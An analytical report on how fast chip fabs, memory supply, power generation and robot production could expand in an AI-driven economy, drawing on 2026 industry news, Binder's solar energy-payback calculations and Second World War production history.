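Raising the yield helps most in new fabs. If 70% of the chips on a wafer work, a perfect process would produce 1.43 times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. Mature processes have much less to gain. TSMC's yield is already above 98% for the packaging step that joins AI processors to their memory, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

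Fabs can also get more out of their machines. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers per hour, and Tom's Hardware notes that these add capacity much sooner than new fabs do. A new EUV model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13%. But a faster lithography machine raises output only if the fab's other machines can keep up. 周 reports that TSMC is converting some equipment from an older process to a newer one, which lets it make more of the chips customers want without a new building.

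Redesigned chips could bring a larger gain, since a better layout can do more computation with the same area of silicon. AI could make the design stage very short, but the fab would still need new masks, which carry the chip's patterns, and a full run of wafers before anyone could test the chip. Correcting a serious fault in the first version could take several more months.

### What needs new plants

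Fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, which suggests that much of the American construction time is not physically necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to crews that don't work around the clock. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, quoted in Semiconductor Digest, puts more weight on experience. He said Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the crews build fabs every day and already know what to do.

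Suppose an American fab takes 38 months to produce its first wafers and another 18 to reach a good yield, for a total of 56 months. The engineer's largest saving from better planning, 6 months, would cut the total to 50. Building at Taiwan's pace of about 20 months would cut it to 38. An AI that guided every worker could perhaps make up for some of the workers' lack of experience, and a government that badly wanted chips could speed up permits. But these changes would not speed up fabs in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made and construction is already fast.

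Robots could shorten construction everywhere, including in Taiwan. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, according to Semiconductor Digest. Completing 35 million hours of work in 20 months would take about 10,000 people working ordinary hours, or about 2,500 robots working at human speed almost nonstop. Adding more robots could shorten construction further, until they got in each other's way or had to wait for concrete and machines.

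The engineer considered robots mainly as technicians inside a finished fab, where they would add little. They could matter much more in the factories that make lithography machines and their parts. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a shortage of skilled people will limit the output of AI chips over the next decade, though they still find a significant expansion plausible. If they are right, AGI with good robots would remove the main limit. The engineer, however, thinks training could soon supply enough technicians. Even with unlimited skilled labour, ASML's suppliers would have to build and equip new workshops before they could make many more parts.

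### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 shows how fast the industry responds when customers want far more than it can make. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move faster. The three main makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, shifted production to HBM, so ordinary memory for phones and computers also ran short and became much more expensive, according to 3DTested's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The shift gave AI companies more memory fairly quickly, but mostly by taking it from other buyers.

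Memory makers lacked the capacity to process enough wafers. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said the industry would fall more than 20% short of demand through 2030 (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026). In June he promised that SK Hynix would double its wafer capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year. In July Kwak Noh-jung, the company's chief executive, said 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, 2026). SK Hynix and Samsung have joined a South Korean plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years, and Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035.

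Little of this capacity will arrive soon. On 27 August 2026, just after SK Hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana, Kwak said he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. According to the Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026), the plant will open its cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines work, in the second half of 2028 and begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029. That is about three years from groundbreaking to volume production, for a plant that will package HBM rather than make its wafers. Also in August 2026, SK Hynix's board approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031, most of it for new fabs in South Korea.

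SK Hynix's forecasts deserve some caution, because a company that sells memory benefits when people believe memory will stay scarce. Kwak gave the July interview on the day the company's shares began trading in New York. The bank UBS expected the shortage of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to last at least until the second quarter of 2028, which is compatible with Kwak's forecast but much less definite. A shortage through 2030 also requires demand to keep growing at nearly the pace of supply. If supply is 20% below demand and demand stops growing, makers need 25% more capacity to close the gap, which they would have in under two years if capacity grew 15% a year.

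### Caution about investing

Some of the shortage comes from decisions companies made years earlier. A fab that opened in 2026 probably needed its owner's approval in 2023 or before. SK Hynix made an operating loss in 2023, so it had little reason to build. Financial News (2026) reports that Kwak explained the industry's past mistakes at a press conference after the Indiana groundbreaking. He said companies found it hard to predict demand because they all sold much the same products and all expanded at once. He thinks orders tailored to particular customers have made demand easier to predict. Some investors still worry that the new fabs will open just as demand falls.

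Chey has given quite different estimates of how long it takes to add capacity. He told reporters in June that a new memory fab takes at least three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity over five years* (2026) reports from the same event that a fab on a new site takes more than five years. In March he had said that extra wafers take four to five years. He was probably counting different things, such as an extra fab at an existing site or a new site that needs land, power and water. South Korean fabs took an average of 20 months from the start of construction to production, so much of a five-year wait must fall outside construction.

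The American government finalised its grants and loans for SK Hynix's Indiana plant in December 2024. The company broke ground 20 months later and should reach volume production about three years after that. Physical work cannot explain the 20-month wait, and an owner certain of demand could have spent that time building. But even after companies had seen the shortage and committed the money, they expected to wait years for new plants, so higher profits alone did not produce more wafers in 2026.

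An AI-run economy could avoid the delays caused by caution by ordering fabs before it needed them. But if AGI arrived unexpectedly, it would have to start with the fabs and lithography machines that cautious human companies had already ordered.

### Chips and the number of AI workers

Chips matter more to AI than to most industries because every AI worker needs time on a chip, so the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. Other inputs, such as electricity for data centres, matter too. A shortage of copper would slow the construction of an AI economy, but a shortage of chips would also leave fewer AIs to plan and direct it.

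*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts world output of AI chips at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips a year, although its own inputs imply nearly 6 million. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, far faster than the 14% annual growth SEMI expects in advanced chip capacity. Both can be right because AI companies have been taking a growing share of the world's wafers and each new chip does more work than the last. Once AI chips use nearly all the advanced wafers, supply will depend much more on new fabs and better designs.

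The growth rate strongly affects how soon there could be a billion AI workers, the number Denain and Ho proposed modelling. In the table, production starts at 5 million chips a year, chips already in use are not counted, and no chips wear out.

| Growth in chip output | Years to a billion AI workers, one per chip | Years with ten per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 25 | 10 |
| 30% a year | 15 | 7 |
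| Doubling every ten months | 6 | 3.5 |

Running ten AI workers on each chip would save more time than raising growth from 14% to 30%, and it would need no new fab. If AIs found software that made this possible within a few months, the number of AI workers could grow tenfold while the next fab was still under construction. This is the strongest reason to doubt that chip factories would hold back an AI economy at the start. The engineer accepts that better algorithms could let AI improve rapidly without more hardware, and limits the argument to manufacturing.

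A single company could also get more chips without anyone making new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that one AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. By buying or renting the rest, a company could in principle increase its supply tenfold if it started with 10%, or 2.5-fold if it started with 40%. Its rivals would lose those chips, so the world would have no more AI workers than before unless the buyer used the chips better.

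Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. Copies of an AI running on one chip can share the numbers that encode what it has learned, but each copy needs its own memory for its current task. More efficient software can reduce the memory each copy needs, but running many more copies would still tend to increase demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix expects to remain scarce through 2030.

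## Expanding the power supply

Every extra chip, refinery, fab and robot would need electricity. In 2026, even well-funded companies building AI data centres face waits of several years for generators, transformers and grid connections. An economy with unlimited robots might expand its power supply much faster. Binder estimates that a solar power system designed to spread as fast as possible could double about every 16 days.

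### Waiting for turbines and transformers

Many American data centres will burn natural gas in turbines that drive generators. A new gas turbine takes six years on average to arrive in the United States, according to an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted in Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. The average wait in 2021 was about two years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Power stations also need transformers to raise the voltage of electricity before it enters a long-distance line. Balaraman's *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel* gives the waits for transformers and circuit breakers.

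| Equipment | Recent lead time | Earlier lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 6 years (2026) | 2 years (2021) |
| Transformers for power stations | Over 160 weeks (early 2026) | 143 weeks (2024) |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 125 weeks (late 2025) | 77 weeks (2023) |

Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA, but a dealer told Reuters that a new 14.5-megawatt model takes five years.

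Most of the wait for a turbine is probably time in a queue. Customers have ordered over 100 gigawatts of turbines, while the world's factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy has orders for almost 70 gigawatts (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). If every turbine factory in the world worked only on these two backlogs, clearing them would take about three years.

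The transformer maker Entogo argues that its industry's long waits also come from queues. In a 2026 press release, *Power Equipment, Not Compute, Now Sets the AI Data Center Timeline*, the company claims to ship standard models in 12 weeks on average. Entogo has an obvious interest in saying so, and its standard models are probably smaller than the transformers with the longest waits. Materials limit production too. Transformer cores need a special electrical steel that only one American company makes, according to The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

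Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, published by cash.ch, reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects production capacity to reach 87 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 111 in 2030, still short of expected demand of 129. In *China is killing the US on energy*, an interview with Patel, Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, attributes this caution to the risk for lenders. A lender that finances a bigger turbine factory today sees the benefit in three to five years, and the factory must then stay busy for 20 years to repay the loan. By then the AI boom may have ended, or solar power may have become much cheaper than gas.

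### How the fastest data centres got power

The quickest builders avoided the queues. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set up its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Handmer told Patel that xAI adapted an existing building, drew gas from a local pipeline and ran truck-mounted generators in the car park.

Larger sites have taken longer, but still much less than six years. Construction of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, began in June 2024. About 27 months later, on 10 September 2026, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings were ready. That is less than half the average wait for a new turbine. Epoch AI puts the six buildings' capacity at 618 megawatts, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

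Other companies are looking for substitutes. In April 2026 Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, totalling 650 megawatts. Some developers buy used turbines or put more than 100 small ones on a single site. The Finnish company Wärtsilä has sold American data centres about 3 gigawatts of piston engines that run on gas. Data centres can afford these substitutes because electricity makes up only about 10% of their costs, by Handmer's estimate.

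These workarounds could get an AI company its first gigawatt quickly, but they add little capacity overall and could not double the world's power supply. An analyst told Reuters that the supply of used turbines is too small to offset much of the delay. When a data centre buys one, another buyer goes without, and small rural utilities already complain of record waits and rising prices.

### The Texas pause

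Companies that want power from the grid also need permission to connect. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT studies whether its lines and power stations can cope with each large new user. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in this process before any more could move forward. Requests to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% came from data centres (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Abbott said such growth could endanger the grid. He also wanted to know how much water the data centres would use and how much public money they would receive.

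ERCOT paused its first group study of large users the same day. It also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott halted the environmental permits as well. Permitting had resumed by 16 November, but on 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December.

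The pause delays some projects more than others. The law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order does not forbid construction. However, a company with a finished data centre and no permission to switch it on loses every day of the pause. A company still waiting for its study may lose no time if ERCOT meets the deadline of 9 April 2027 for the results. In August ERCOT had not moved that deadline, and it expected the audit to take several months but less than nine.

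This delay comes entirely from rules, though the audit may eventually shorten the queue. The head of the state's utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September ERCOT provisionally placed projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top category and 128 gigawatts in the next, and it excluded 302 gigawatts from the group study.

### Why energy payback time limits growth

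Even without delays from queues or permits, a power system's own energy output limits how fast it can grow. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all the electricity goes into making more panels, each panel supplies a tenth of the energy needed to make another every day. The number of panels can then grow by at most 10% a day, doubling about every seven days. In general, with an energy payback time of T, the growth rate can be no higher than 1/T, even if labour, land and machines are unlimited.

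Binder applies the same idea to whole industries. He uses American input-output tables, which record purchases between industries, to calculate how long an industry's equipment must run to produce as much as it takes to make that equipment. He counts indirect inputs, such as the electricity used to make the steel in a power station. In the figures below, robots and chips do the work that people do now, factories run as hard as they would in an emergency, and solar power replaces fossil fuels.

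| Industry | Payback time | Highest growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power (solar) | 1.6 years | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 19 days | 19 | 13 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 36 | 7 days |

Solar power is by far the tightest limit of any industry Binder lists. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, since conventional power generation pays back in about a month and oil and gas extraction in about six weeks. But a fast-growing economy would use up the fuel and emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. Binder also sets aside nuclear power, because large reactors take a long time to build.

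### The duckweed objection

A critic of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for self-copying factories argued that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself before its panels have produced enough energy to make the next set. With present panels that takes about a year, so the factories could not double every few days or weeks, however good their robots were.

Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year. Duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in days. The reader also expected very capable AIs to develop fusion power that would outperform solar. The critic largely agreed, but noted that panels cannot become many times more efficient because physics limits how much sunlight they can convert. A much shorter payback time would therefore require panels that take much less energy to make. Such panels would have to be thinner but still strong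 enough to survive windstorms.

Duckweed shows that something powered by sunlight can copy itself in less than a year. It is weak evidence about power stations, though, because it doesn't produce electricity, store it for the night or send it to a distant factory. Those tasks account for most of the energy Binder's design requires.

### A solar system built to last one year

Binder asks how short the payback time could become with known physics and decades of better engineering. The best steelworks and aluminium smelters already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy per kilogram, which limits further savings there, so he reduces the amount of material instead.

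His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll over the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass-covered panel. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, generate the electricity, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Most of the rest is plastic, with thin coatings to keep out water and resist scratches.

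The panel's own payback time follows from a few numbers:

1. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night.
2. The panel converts 25% of this, and dust, heat and other losses take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts.
3. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ.
4. Forty watts supply 3.46 MJ a day, so the panel pays back its energy in about 1.2 days.

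A complete system also needs cables, converters, batteries and power lines. In Binder's main example, the system stores electricity for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres. One watt of steady output supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so each MJ per watt needed to build the system adds 11.6 days to the payback time.

| Part | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
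| Panels | 0.154 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.174 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The power line takes more energy to build than the panels do. It consists of bare aluminium wires on steel towers and runs at 500,000 volts above and below ground voltage. Doubling the voltage reduces the required cross-section of wire to a quarter, but higher voltages need taller towers, and Binder finds that the two effects balance at around this level. Placing the factories next to the panels would reduce the payback time to 4.3 days, while a 3,000-kilometre line would raise it to 28 days.

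The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Ore makes up about three quarters of their weight and takes very little energy to obtain. The batteries return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs more panels. Binder accepts the lower efficiency because lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

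Everything in the system is designed to last only one year, which would be wasteful today but makes sense in a fleet that grows very fast. If the fleet doubled every month, panels built a year earlier would be only about 1/4,000 of it, and replacing them would take almost no extra production. Even if growth stopped, the owners could rebuild the whole system every year with about 3% of its output, not counting the factories.

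### Adding delays and factories

Payback time does not take account of when the energy is spent. Energy used to refine copper today yields no electricity until robots have installed the finished system. For this design, the average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days. In a growing fleet, energy spent early costs more, because it could have gone into panels that would already be producing. The growth rate g then has to satisfy

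g × T × e^(g × L) = 1

where T is the payback time and L is the average delay, or lag. With no lag, g is 1/T, or 365/10.4, which is about 35 a year. With a lag of 2.4 days, it falls to 29. Checking this in years, T is 0.0285 and L is 0.0066. Multiplying 29 by 0.0285 gives 0.83, e^(29 × 0.0066) is 1.21, and the product of the two is 1.

The same 2.4-day lag would slow growth with today's solar panels by less than half a per cent, because their payback time is 1.6 years. The lag matters much more when the payback time is very short. For a system with no batteries or long power line, Binder finds a payback time of 1.7 days and a lag of 1.8 days, and the lag cuts the highest growth rate from 210 a year to 109.

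Transport would add to these lags. Materials go through two or three stages of transport, so a ten-day delay at each would raise the average lag in the main example to roughly 27 days. By the same formula, the fleet would then double about every 19 days instead of every nine.

Building the factories that make the equipment also takes energy. One of Binder's aluminium smelting cells takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, and the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62 million MJ to make. Building the cell therefore takes as much energy as making about 16 days' worth of its aluminium. An ordinary smelter spreads that energy over years of production. But if the number of cells grows exponentially at a rate of 20 per year, their average age is a twentieth of a year, or 18 days. Building the cells then adds almost 90% to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

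Binder repeats this calculation for 36 processes. With the growth rate g measured per day, the payback time including factories is

T = 10.4 + 154 × g

days. Since g cannot exceed 1/T, the highest possible value solves 154g² + 10.4g = 1, which gives 0.054 a day, or 20 a year. The few weeks needed to build each factory reduce growth further.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
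|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy for the system and its factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Energy for both, with all processing and building delays | 16 | 16 days |

### How much could go wrong

The 16-day estimate is for a mature system growing as fast as energy would allow, and no such system exists yet. Binder published the estimate online without peer review. He designed the system with help from the AI model Claude, which also estimated how heavy most of the factories would be and how long each would take to build.

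One of Binder's checks suggests that the factory estimates are not badly wrong. He repeated the calculation using the amount of capital that American industry has today, and the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before any delays. So even if Claude's estimates of the factories' mass are much too low, the system could still double in about a month. The check provides little evidence about building times. Handmer thinks the United States could build a complete solar supply chain, from raw materials to finished panels, in two years or less if the government treated it as urgently as a war. That would be fast for people but much slower than in Binder's calculation, where factories take weeks to build.

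Binder also assumes that there are as many robots as the work requires. A power line carrying one gigawatt for 1,000 kilometres needs about 13,000 tonnes of steel towers. At his figure of 24 hours of work per tonne, putting up the towers takes about 312,000 hours of work. Finishing in the day and a half he allows would take almost 9,000 robots working without stopping. An economy that had only just begun to make capable robots could not spare that many for each gigawatt.

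The technology is also unproven. Perovskite cells have reached high efficiencies in laboratories, but they degrade in moisture and heat, and nobody makes two-layer perovskite film on anything like this scale. No one has shown that a stapled plastic sheet would survive a year of storms. The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, though Binder says simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

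Failures of this kind would hurt growth less than one might expect. If the fleet doubled every 16 days, panels more than three months old would make up only about 2% of it, so a panel lasting three months would be nearly as useful as one lasting a year. Even if the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder thinks, the payback time would rise only from 10.4 days to about 26, because the panels account for a small part of the total energy.

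Land and materials become a problem at a large scale. After losses in the batteries and the line, each square metre of panel delivers about 26 watts. Supplying 18 terawatts, Binder's figure for present world power, would take about 680,000 square kilometres of panels, almost the area of Texas. The perovskite would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, about a quarter of known reserves and several decades of production at today's rate. Binder thinks producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Copper is less of a problem because the system would need about 16 million tonnes, or eight months of mining at the present rate.

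The estimate also leaves out permits, and at this speed even a short review would matter. The Texas audit will have lasted 129 days if ERCOT files its reports on time. A fleet that doubled every 16 days would grow more than 250-fold in that time. Its owners could apply in advance, but they would need permission to build hundreds of times as much as they had. A government that wanted such growth would need to approve whole regions at once.

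Binder warns that robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains than solar panels, could limit growth more tightly, and that this limit is hard to calculate from basic physics. By his figures, machine tools with their present payback time of 29 days could grow at a rate of at most 12.6 per year, below the 16 he finds for solar power. They would also have to improve before the economy could use electricity that doubled every 16 days.

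## Converting factories to new products

A fast-growing economy would need new kinds of machines before it could finish new factories to make them. The quickest way to make them might be to convert plants that already have buildings, tools and workers. American industry did this on a huge scale during the Second World War, and some forecasters expect AI companies to convert car plants to robot production in the same way, but faster.

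### American aircraft production, 1940 to 1944

American factories delivered 16 times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The total weight of the aircraft rose about 45-fold, because factories also shifted to larger ones.

| Year | Military aircraft | Number compared with the year before | Weight compared with the year before |
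|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |

On average, the number doubled every 12 months and the weight every nine. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the military cut its orders.

Aircraft output tripled in 1941, and the growth came from older plants. None of the new combat-aircraft plants approved after June 1940 had produced an aircraft by the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II. Most of the older plants had run little more than one shift a day before the war, and their owners had since extended them, partly with British and French money. An industry with spare hours and recently extended plants could therefore triple its output in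 a year, but only of products it already knew how to make.

Starting a new product took much longer. The same chapter gives the average time that different kinds of plant needed to reach full production.

| Change | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months (18 to the first acceptable aircraft) |
| Switching a plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
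| Expanding a working plant | 21 months |
| New aircraft-engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | About 23 months |

Converting a car-engine plant saved almost no time because making the special machinery took about as long as building a new plant. Plants that switched to a different aircraft lost much less than 28 months of output because they kept making the old type while they prepared for the new one.

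### What the aircraft factories lacked

At first the aircraft factories were short of machine tools, the machines that cut, drill and grind metal parts. Almost every major manufacturer blamed this shortage for delays at some point between 1940 and 1943. A bomber plant in Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half. By the end of 1942 the industry had most of the tools it needed, and aluminium was becoming the main shortage.

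In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Omaha, Tulsa, Fort Worth and Kansas City were working at 20% of capacity or less, so floor space was not limiting production. Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed delays in early 1943 mainly on poor management, while the air force blamed a lack of materials. Wilson's view is plausible, because the five leading aircraft makers had grown from an average of 3,500 employees each to over 100,000 in five years and had few experienced managers. The disagreement matters for forecasts about AI because AI could supply planners and engineers very quickly, but not aluminium.

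Some of the delay came from disputes over money rather than from production. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers refused to sign contracts until Congress changed the rules on profits and taxes. Seven weeks after Congress funded 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had contracts for only 33. The government eventually provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

Car companies were also slow to convert, because none wanted to stop making cars while its rivals continued. They said only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. The government halted production of passenger cars after 31 January 1942, and by June the companies had converted 66% of their tools.

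### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo ship that American yards built in great numbers from 1941. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* recounts that its design began with plans British shipbuilders brought over in September 1940, when they came to order 60 freighters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* gives the average time from laying a ship's keel to delivering it.

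| Ships | Average time |
|---|---|
| First ship at each of the nine largest yards | 237 days |
| 41st to 50th at the same yards | 59 days |
| 91st to 100th at the same yards | 51 days |
| 191st to 200th at the four yards that built so many | 32 days |
| All 2,404 ships delivered by October 1944 | 62 days |

Economists have often treated this improvement as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster with practice. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) gives another explanation, which is that crews built the first ships in unfinished yards. In January 1942 a yard in Maine had four ships under construction but only three of its seven planned cranes working. A senior official told Congress that a new yard took about a year to build and "get really producing".

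The yards also kept adding equipment. The government eventually spent three times the amount it first approved for facilities at Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Some of the most efficient yards had 80-ton cranes instead of the usual 20-ton ones, so they could build a ship's whole deckhouse on land and lift it into place.

Thompson's 1997 draft concludes that learning explains almost none of the rise in output per worker at the Calship shipyard. The published version, Thompson (2001), claims only that including the new data on equipment changes estimates of learning. If equipment did matter more than practice, even builders who knew everything from the first day would have had to wait for equipment such as cranes.

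The most famous Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, went from keel-laying to launch in under five days, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. Its yard delivered it after seven days. Thompson calls this a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. Even ordinary build times leave out some of the work, because they start at keel-laying and yards could prepare large sections before then.

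The time per ship is also a poor measure of throughput. Calship's fastest Liberty ship took 31 days, but the yard delivered 336 of them in about 26 months, or one every 2.4 days, because it had up to 16 berths and worked on many ships at once. Across all yards and types of merchant ship, monthly deliveries rose sixfold during 1942, from about 198,000 tons in January to 1.2 million tons in December.

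Shipyards gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality. More than 15% of Liberty ships suffered serious cracks in their hulls. Thompson estimates that at Calship the chance of a crack rose from almost zero for the ships that took the most labour to nearly a third for those that took the least. Design changes later cut the risk to about a tenth. Few ships sank as a result of cracks. A 1944 congressional report, cited by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counted five lost to structural failure out of 2,570.

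### The Willow Run bomber plant

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, often cited as proof that a car company can switch to aircraft, was a new factory, not a converted car factory. Ford built it with government money to make B-24 heavy bombers by the methods it used for cars.

Crews broke ground on Ford's Willow Run plant on 18 April 1941, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. The first Ford-made B-24 left the line within 14 months, and Ford needed about two more years to reach its promised rate of one an hour, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours in April 1944. Willow Run therefore took less time than the average new plant to produce its first aircraft (14 months against 18) but more time to reach full production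 (about 36 months against 31).

Sherman, in a local newspaper, describes nearly 1,000 people working around the clock to design the tools for a bomber with more than a million parts and 400,000 rivets. While they worked, the Army issued eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941. Later changes delayed or even stopped production.

The air force eventually dealt with such changes by letting factories keep making a standard model and altering the finished aircraft at separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. This kept the assembly lines moving, but it meant that aircraft often left the factory needing more work before they were ready for combat.

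In 1944 Willow Run's aircraft output, measured by weight, was more than half of Germany's. But Henry Ford had claimed in 1940 that he could make 1,000 aircraft of a standard design a day, and Willow Run made about 17 a day at its peak. The comparison is a little unfair because the B-24 was a very large aircraft, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates from manufacturers who have not yet tried to make the product.

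### Synthetic rubber and other sudden increases in demand

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, collects cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to produce far more. It compares yearly output growth before and after demand jumped.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Growth after divided by growth before |
|---|---|---|---|
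| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

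Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, so even a modest tonnage was a huge percentage increase. Denain and Rivière note that the industry took four years to build despite wartime urgency and vast public funding. Factories that turned rubber into tyres already existed, but butadiene, the main ingredient of the new rubber, was scarce, and making it required new chemical plants.

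### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière use these cases to ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They start from production in 2025, assume that people run the expansion, and leave out the possibility that robots help build more robots.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | About 16,000 | 6 months |
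| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Drones and wheeled robots are close to that average, but humanoids and four-legged robots have grown much faster and robotic arms much more slowly. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 64,000 in 2026 and 256,000 in 2027. But that pace may not last, because rapid growth is easier from a small base and humanoids can do little useful work, so most buyers so far want them for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that growth slows and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

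They then suppose that demand jumps at that point and that growth accelerates by as much as it did in the most comparable past cases, a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The calculation for humanoids is roughly as follows:

1. Before the jump, output doubles every nine months, which means it grows 2.5-fold a year.
2. Multiplying by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year.
3. Over three years, output grows between 44-fold and 170-fold.
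4. From a base of 200,000, it reaches about 9 million to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 million to 30 million.

The range is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. The same calculation gives about 5.5 million with the drones' factor of 1.2 and more than 300 million with the rubber industry's 4.7.

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that it would take about 40,000 workers to build the plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

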